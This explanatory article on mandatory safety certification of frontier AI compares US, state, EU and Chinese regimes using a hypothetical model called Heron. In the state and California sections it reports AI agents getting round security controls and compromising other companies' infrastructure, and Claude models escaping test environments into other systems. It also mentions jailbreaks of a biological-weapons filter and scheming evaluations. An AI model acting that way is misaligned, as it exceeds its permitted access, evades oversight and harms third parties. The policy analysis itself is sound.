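# Mandatory safety certification of frontier AI systems before deployment

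## What certification before deployment means

Under proposals for mandatory safety certification, a developer could not lawfully release one of the most capable AI systems until an independent body had examined it and found that it met a set standard. The United States already requires this kind of approval for new airliners and medicines, but not for AI. A company that finishes a new model decides for itself when the model is safe enough to release, subject to some duties to publish and report.

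The proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best, across a broad set of capability tests.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed US regime based mainly on aircraft certification. It defines "approval regulation" as a rule that bars a firm from marketing a product, or in some versions even developing it, without a regulator's explicit approval. That approval rests on experiments that demonstrate safety. Any rule that makes release unlawful until some condition is met can be called a gate, and under certification the condition is a certificate. The certifier may be a government agency or a government-accredited private body.

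### Models, systems and deployment

Suppose a company called Larkfield has finished training a model called Heron. Heron is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until they turn a user's text into useful answers. Larkfield builds a system around Heron by adding standing instructions, tools such as web search, filters that block dangerous requests, and an app that people use to access it.

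The difference matters because the same weights can be used in very different systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and that internal systems may have capabilities that customers don't get, such as launching new training runs. A good test result for Heron in the public app is weak evidence about Heron with its filters off. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an evaluator judges one component and applies the verdict to the whole system. They would also examine the company's decision-making and security. Security matters because someone who steals Heron's weights can run them without the filters.

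Deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists as pending in committee, defines the word in roughly this way. The bill excludes access that a developer gives mainly to get help developing or evaluating the model. A certification law would need the same exception, or Larkfield would break the law by giving Heron to its certifier.

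Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, and it can go on for a long time before anyone outside sees the model. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially in-house before deploying it. Authors disagree about whether internal use counts as deployment, and Brundage and colleagues say it does. The definition matters because a certification requirement that applies only at release does not cover those earlier months. Kwon and Casper trace this gap to an assumption that AI law inherited from product law, that risk comes from use outside the company and duties can therefore begin when the product reaches the market.

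Many laws use training compute to define which models they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Compute is a stand-in for capability, and Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability directly because it is more closely related to risk.

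### One release under five rules

Larkfield trained Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to release the model on 1 June to 20 million subscribers and to a hospital group that will use it to sort incoming patients. Its own testers have found one serious flaw: a persistent user can persuade Heron to bypass its filter on biological weapons about one time in fifty. The kind of rule Larkfield faces determines what has to happen on 1 June.

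Under a duty to publish, Larkfield must post a safety report. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require a report no later than the model's release, with the results of the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk. Larkfield may not knowingly misstate those results, but if it describes the flaw honestly, it has met its duty and can release Heron on schedule.

An audit of a company's compliance with its own policy may not affect when a model is released. The same bill would have large developers hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether they have substantially complied with their published safety framework. If Larkfield's framework tolerates a failure rate of one in fifty, Larkfield passes with a model that fails that often. The word "certified" can be confusing here because it is also used for this kind of audit. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes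 most large developers under the bill as "certified simply for their compliance with a chosen framework", while licensed assessors would vet only the very largest on whether their safety practices are adequate. That second review is much closer to what a certifier would assess, but it examines the company on a recurring schedule, with a report at least every six months, and Larkfield does not have to wait for it before releasing Heron.

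A licence attaches to the company, not the model. If Larkfield holds one on 1 June, it can release Heron and the next model after that. Aviation handles company and product separately. The Federal Aviation Administration's *How it Works* (2026) explains that the agency issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build it consistently. The FRONTIER Act contains a requirement that resembles a licence but demands much less. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. That is strictly a gate, but the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts, so Heron's flaw has no bearing on it.

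The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found safety problems that developers then fixed. Larkfield might well repair its filter after such a test, but it could also legally skip the test, or read the results and release the model anyway.

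A law can require a test before release without making release depend on passing it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework centred on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, and pointed out that CAISI could not block deployment and that developers could release a model if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and developers would release untested models despite the requirement.

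Of these rules, only certification can stop the release because of the flaw itself. By 1 June, Larkfield needs a certificate that covers Heron with these safeguards and for these users. If the certifier finds the filter inadequate, it refuses, and Larkfield has to fix the filter and reapply. The certifier might approve the hospital system, which has a few trained users, but refuse the public app. Larkfield also has to wait if the certifier is slow, even if Heron is safe.

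### How aircraft and drug approval work

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* section bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate in effect. A new airliner gets one by conforming to a design that the FAA has already approved, and most of the work is in getting the design approved. The manufacturer first briefs the agency and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the exact set of rules the design must meet, including special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover. Next, the manufacturer plans how it will demonstrate compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. Ground and flight tests begin only after the FAA agrees to these plans. The agency inspects prototypes and oversees the flight tests before issuing the type certificate. A major change to the design needs its own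 approval, as the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* sets out, and the agency can later amend, suspend or revoke a certificate.

Drug law works by a similar prohibition. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, no one may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect for it. The Food and Drug Administration mostly does not test drugs itself. The company runs the laboratory work and the trials in people, and agency scientists review the data it submits. They have six to ten months to decide once an application is complete, according to the FDA's *Step 4* guide, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. Under the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, reviewers must find that the drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended population. A drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment can therefore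 be approved with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. The amount of evidence required is a matter of policy and can change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency began to require one main clinical trial by default in most cases, where it had generally expected two.

The FAA checks whether a design meets a list of requirements that the agency and the applicant settled before the tests. The FDA waits for the results, then judges whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. An AI law could copy either approach, and a certifier would need quite different things from Larkfield in each case.

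US drug approval also took decades to become as strict as it is now. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts how Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made firms submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required firms to show that their drugs work.

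### Tiers, and a compact version of the rule

Few people want every chatbot to go through extensive testing, so most proposals sort systems or developers into tiers and place heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. Every frontier developer would publish reports. The yearly audit would apply only to developers whose revenue over three years exceeded $50 million and who spent $1 billion or more on developing AI in that time, and the licensed assessor requirement only to those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Size is easy to check, but it is a fairly indirect measure of danger, since a small company can build a dangerous model.

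*Mandatory Safety Thresholds for AI Deployment* (2026), a short working paper from the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, bases its certification requirement on what a system can do and whom it reaches. Frontier systems "deployed to large populations or in sensitive contexts" would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before deployment. The developer would have to renew it every year, or after a significant change in capability. The paper is useful here because its rule can be stated almost completely in two sentences, but it carries little authority. The foundation is a little-known Wyoming non-profit, founded in 2026, and all six papers on its website date from March of that year. The paper opens with three alarming AI incidents and cites no source for any of them. It also describes drug law before 1962 as allowing sales without a systematic showing of safety, which overlooks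 the 1938 act.

The foundation has published the proposal in two versions that disagree. The document expands the acronym MASC as "Mandatory AI Safety Certification" and the web page as "Minimum AI Safety Certification", and the tiers differ in substance. (A model card, in the table below, is a short description of a model's uses and limits; red-team testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.)

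| Tier | Document version | Web version |
|---|---|---|
| I | Systems below a capability threshold: file a model card with the regulator | All general-purpose systems: publish a model card, run a set of safety benchmarks, name a legally responsible entity |
| II | Systems at or above the threshold with under one million users: comply with a standard red-team protocol and file the results | Frontier systems: add an independent evaluation, a risk assessment and a public report |
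| III | Frontier systems with over one million users or a sensitive use: obtain an accredited auditor's certificate and monitor the system in real time | Systems with potential for catastrophe: add government review, public comment and explicit authorisation |

In the document version, Heron's 20 million subscribers and the hospital would each put it in the top tier, and a private auditor decides whether it can be released. In the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's web version, the requirements depend instead on whether Heron has shown that it could help someone cause mass casualties. If the hole in the biological-weapons filter is enough to show that, a new government body, the AI Safety Certification Authority, has to authorise the release. If not, Heron needs an independent evaluation and a published report, but the paper specifies no result that would block its release.

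Even the more compact version leaves some systems without a tier. An app with five million users whose model is above the threshold but short of the frontier has too many users for Tier II and too little capability for Tier III. Drafting errors like this are easy to fix, but the disagreement between the versions is harder to resolve because a rule based on reach and a rule based on catastrophic potential will cover different systems.

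### What a rule has to settle

A legislator who wanted to apply such a rule to Heron would begin with what Larkfield already owes under existing law, and how far that falls short of requiring certification before release. The legislator would then decide whether compute, company size or test results determine if Heron is a frontier model, how many users make a large population, and whether sorting hospital patients is a sensitive use if a nurse checks every decision. The next decisions are how often the filter may fail before the system is too dangerous to release, who makes that finding, who pays them, and who ensures that they are competent and independent of Larkfield. These assessors need tests, and they need to know how much a passed test proves about a system that millions of people will use in ways nobody tried. The certificate has to state what it covers and when it lapses, for instance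 if Larkfield gives Heron a new tool in August. The legislator also has to decide how to treat a company that releases a model without a certificate, and one that runs its best model only in-house. Finally, the legislator has to decide whether the harm certification would prevent justifies delaying every model that was already safe.

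## How close current rules come to certification

In December 2026, Larkfield could release Heron in the United States without anyone's permission. The European Union requires more of developers before a model reaches the market, but lets them judge most of the results themselves. Among the large AI-producing jurisdictions, only China requires a government office to accept an assessment of a general-purpose chatbot before its public release, and that assessment deals mainly with forbidden content.

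Many governments would struggle to run a certification system even if they passed a law requiring one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to rate 24 countries. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment.

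### Testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI already does some of a certifier's work, but it has no authority over whether a model is released. Its testers attack models and try to get past their safeguards. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release, and it had previously worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

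The administration has renamed the body twice since inheriting it as the US AI Safety Institute. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most writing still uses the older acronym. The law firm expects the new Congress to ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. Doubts about either would be a problem for a certifier. Carvao wants Congress to set the scope and deadlines of testing in a statute that would survive a change of administration.

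President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second voluntary review channel, this one for models with strong hacking abilities. The administration had reportedly considered making the reviews mandatory. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but postponed signing, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as worrying that the order would get in the way of the US lead over China.

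Under the order, several agencies had until 1 August to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer that thinks its model may qualify can ask the government whether it does, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The two sides then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) sets out this timetable and describes the 30 days as access before release. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, specifies that the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

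The government cannot refuse anything at the end of those 30 days. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. The order does create things that a mandatory system would need. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) counts among them the review window and the classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency administers. Congress could later attach a legal condition to these. However, the benchmarks measure cyber abilities, and the flaw Larkfield already knows about in Heron is in its filter on biological weapons, so Larkfield could complete the whole procedure without anyone examining that flaw.

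Outsiders have had trouble judging the procedure. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress need full access to the framework as they work on their own rules. Legislators can hardly decide whether to make a review mandatory without knowing what it involves, though some secrecy is reasonable because a published hacking benchmark is easier to game.

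### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

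The outside auditor is the part of the accord that most resembles a certifier, but it audits the company's controls and reports its findings to the board. If the auditor told Larkfield's board in May that Heron's filter was too weak, the accord would commit the board to seeing the problem fixed, but would not let the auditor postpone the June release.

The companies have since accepted deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December, reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. So the auditors will start work about a month before the minimum standards are due.

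The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. WilmerHale advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, which suggests that breaking a commitment could still cause trouble under other laws.

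### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in June that the executive order was insufficient and that lasting rules had to come from Congress. On 4 June they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state and local rules on model development for three years. Akin reports that the draft drew objections from both parties. A House Democratic commission on AI said it did not support the draft in its current form. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, thought it might protect innovation too little and wanted it to override more state law.

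The part of the draft on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July and referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. It lists no later action. The sponsors still want one national rule, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk.

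The safety report Larkfield would owe at Heron's release would also cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. A substantially modified version would need its own report. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the company could black out trade secrets and details that might endanger public safety or national security. Large developers would also have to tell the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. This duty would cover some of the months before release, when a requirement that applies only at release would have no effect.

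The FRONTIER Act would give the government only a narrow power to intervene. In Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for leaving routine work to licensed private assessors and having the Commerce Department intervene "only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines such a risk as "present or impending". The government would therefore have to show danger before it could act, whereas certification would require Larkfield to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A model whose filter a persistent user can get past one time in fifty might fail certification while posing nothing close to an imminent catastrophic risk.

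An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a programme to evaluate the most advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", a phrase quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would bar a developer from deploying a covered system unless it had taken part in the programme and supplied what the department asked for. A developer that did both would meet this condition whatever the tests found. When Trump signed the June order, Hawley said that he supported it and would go further by making such monitoring mandatory.

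All of these bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers. WilmerHale counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided, and expects AI to be near the top of the agenda.

With those majorities, Democrats could write a certification bill but not enact it alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump has so far preferred that companies police themselves, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A certification requirement would therefore need either his signature or the support of a good many Republicans like Hawley. Democrats would also have to agree on one, and their own commission's objection to the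 June draft suggests that they may not simply adopt the Obernolte–Trahan text.

### What three states require

States moved first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when releasing it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and publish a general framework for managing such risks. The law does not require anyone to hire an outside evaluator or auditor.

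One provision of SB 53 goes beyond publication by making it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. If Larkfield had promised in its framework never to release a model whose biological-weapons filter failed more than one time in a thousand, releasing Heron on 1 June would be unlawful. But Larkfield would have set that limit itself, and could loosen it by publishing the change with a justification. The rule also rewards vague frameworks, because they contain fewer commitments that a company could break.

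*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach. It argues that because developers hold most of the technical expertise and nobody yet knows which safety practices work, the state should let companies design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence, and build up its own ability to check that evidence. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says it should not be the last. Ziosi also expects many governments to want confidence that a model has had proper safety testing before they allow its deployment.

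Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office complains that it is unclear whether any incident in SB 53's first year met the law's threshold for a mandatory report. One of those incidents was an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated, got round security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. The office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says that most of what the public knows about such events comes from voluntary disclosure. Bauer-Kahan has a bill to promote, but the complaint is serious because SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence.

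The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would not have been certification, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the attorney general could have sued afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires published frameworks and incident reports, but no outside audit.

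Illinois is the only one of the three that makes developers hire an outside auditor. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which the governor signed in 2026, requires an independent audit every year, a transparency report before the release of a new or modified frontier model, and a framework that the developer updates annually. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors to accounting firms, which check a company's records and stake their reputation on the result. The Illinois auditor verifies the company's safety protocols and legal compliance. Larkfield would not have to wait for the result before releasing Heron, as with the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act.

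California has meanwhile begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them, although headlines about its new laws can give the impression that frontier developers must now pass an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, his office describes them as the nation's first standards for outside AI audits. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of auditors. The first law, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups to draw up the standards. The second, AB 1405, forbids unregistered firms to offer AI audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license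 independent verification organisations and to recommend a bill.

### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December, the first day of its new session, California's legislature received several stronger proposals. Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, AB 1, would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or disclose information about it.

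The duty to assess models before internal use could catch failures that happen too early for a check at release. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other companies' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during testing.

AB 1 still stops short of certification. According to the summary by Bauer-Kahan's office, the developer assesses the risk and the embedded evaluators provide oversight, but nobody has to approve a release. The evaluators would know far more than an annual auditor does, and the state could use its emergency power to act on what they learned. In *RTFB*, an enthusiastic reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He reports that the Assembly's speaker is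 a co-author and the state attorney general is a co-sponsor, which gives it better prospects than most bills have when introduced.

A companion bill, SB 27, would limit the pace of AI development. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the computing power a company may put into AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and require a delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research and development. The delay would restrict internal use, but the developer would only have to wait, not obtain a finding that the model is safe. Another bill from the same day, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

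Congress could undo much of this. Newsweek notes that the three-year override in the Great American AI Act draft could conflict with California's proposed requirements on testing and controlling AI development. If California would otherwise enact stronger rules, a weak federal law might leave the country further from certification than no federal law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses of AI. Both would apply to Larkfield if it offered Heron to European consumers and hospitals.

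The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Heron exceeds the compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", so Larkfield must notify the European Commission, normally within two weeks of crossing it. Larkfield does not need anyone's approval before release, but it must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

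A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills in the detail for companies that choose to sign. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to send a safety report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises them, around the time of release. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The company still makes that decision itself. Larkfield would have to explain to the AI Office why a failure rate of one in fifty was acceptable, but it could release Heron without waiting for a reply.

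The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No US federal agency can remove an unsafe model from the market under a law written for AI. However, the Commission cannot require providers to get its approval before they release a model.

The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to complete a "conformity assessment" before putting them on the market. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and the triage of emergency patients. The form of assessment depends on the use, and Article 43 sets out three routes.

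- **Internal control** is the route for most of the listed uses. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database.
- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify people by their faces, can use internal control only if the provider has fully applied recognised European standards. If the standards do not exist or the provider departs from them, it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The notified body reviews the documentation, can run its own tests, and issues or refuses a certificate.
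- **AI in products that already need safety approval**, such as medical devices, lifts and machinery, goes through the procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added to it. Where product law calls for a notified body, the AI needs one too.

How Larkfield's hospital system is assessed depends on its intended use. If it only sorts emergency patients into a queue, it is a listed high-risk use and Larkfield can assess it alone. If Larkfield intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, EU medical device law generally puts such software in a class that requires a notified body. This would be certification in the full sense, because an outside organisation could refuse the certificate and selling the system without one would be illegal. The certificate would cover Heron only as a tool for one group of clinicians, while the same weights would reach millions of European consumers on Larkfield's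 own judgment.

The Act originally applied most of these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A certification requirement scheduled before its standards are written could be delayed for the same reason.

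### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Carvao explains that providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities if their service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly any public chatbot. The measures do not apply to companies that only use a model internally.

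The provider first assesses its own service, or pays someone else to, against a standard called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. A national committee issued it as a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators expect applicants to show that they meet it. The 2024 text contains the kind of numerical pass marks that are missing from the American and European rules:

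| What the provider tests | Minimum size of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with people checking a random sample | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Training data, with keywords or classifiers checking a sample | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
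| Questions that the model should answer | A bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The questions have to cover 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination, infringement of privacy and commercial misconduct. The requirement in the last row of the table stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything, including harmless questions about Chinese history or politics.

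Next, the provider submits its assessment report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The application also includes the service agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords, and test questions. The office reviews the documents and tests the model itself, then passes the case to the national administration. If the regulators are satisfied, the service receives a filing number and can launch. A company that builds an app on a model with a filing number usually goes through a lighter provincial registration. The algorithm filing goes into a separate registry.

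Chinese law calls this procedure filing, not licensing, but a company still cannot open its service to the public until the regulator accepts the file. The procedure has the main elements of certification before deployment: a written standard, numerical tests, an official who repeats some of them, and a power to refuse. However, the certifier is a government censor, and Carvao stresses that the system is closely tied to information control. Anyone who borrowed the procedure would want a more independent certifier.

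The pass marks also allow too many failures when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose all 500 questions that a model should refuse were attempts by a persistent user to get past Heron's biological-weapons filter. With a failure rate of one in fifty, Heron would refuse about 490 of them, or 98%, and pass comfortably. A regulator can accept that failure rate for offensive remarks, but it is far too high for instructions that might kill thousands of people.

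### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What must happen before release | Can anyone refuse the release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | The developer gives CAISI access if it has agreed to | No | Voluntary, operating |
| Executive order of 2 June | The developer may offer up to 30 days' access for cyber review | No, the order rejects licensing | Voluntary for developers, in effect |
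| White House accord | Nothing tied to a release; an outside auditor reviews company controls | No | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Publish a report on the model | Only through intervention against imminent catastrophic risk | House bill in committee; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in a federal evaluation | Only if the developer does not take part | Senate bill; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
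| California SB 53 | Publish a report and follow the company's own framework | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | No, an earlier ban on unreasonable risk dropped out | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a report; a separate outside audit takes place yearly | No | Enacted in 2026 |
| California AB 1 | Assess catastrophic risk, also before internal use | No approval step, but the state could issue emergency orders | Bill, introduced on 7 December |
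| EU rules for general-purpose models | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce systemic risks | Not beforehand; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Complete a conformity assessment | Yes, where a notified body is required; otherwise the provider assesses itself | Law; main duties from December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus |
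| China's filing rules | Pass a security assessment and obtain a filing number | Yes, the internet regulator | In force since August 2023 |

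## Deciding which models count as frontier

Heron is an easy case because Larkfield trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations, well above the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A certification law also has to deal with models that are smaller, cheaper to train or a few months behind. If the law misses a dangerous model, nobody has to examine it before release. If it covers a harmless one, certifiers waste time on it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some startups might give up on a product because they could not manage even a light audit.

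Lawmakers can define the frontier by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, what a model can do, or how far it lags behind the best model. Most current rules and bills use compute and money because these proxies are easier to administer than capability tests and more predictable for companies, as Brundage and colleagues accept.

### The thresholds in use

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above it. The EU set its threshold at 10^25. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares these regimes and finds that none imposes duties tied to the computing a model uses after training.

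Several rules add a test of company size. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers above both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover Anthropic itself, proposes combining the EU's compute figure with either of two financial tests.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Who can change the numbers |
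|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Above 10^25 | None | The Commission, up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | The same official, upwards only |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same official, upwards only |
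| California SB 53, most duties | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | The legislature |
| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | An agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |

### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. It needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data:

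training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is an approximation. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Suppose a company called Pinecroft trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold, so European law would presume that the model carries systemic risk. But it is only a little over a third of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, so the House bill would not count it as a frontier model.

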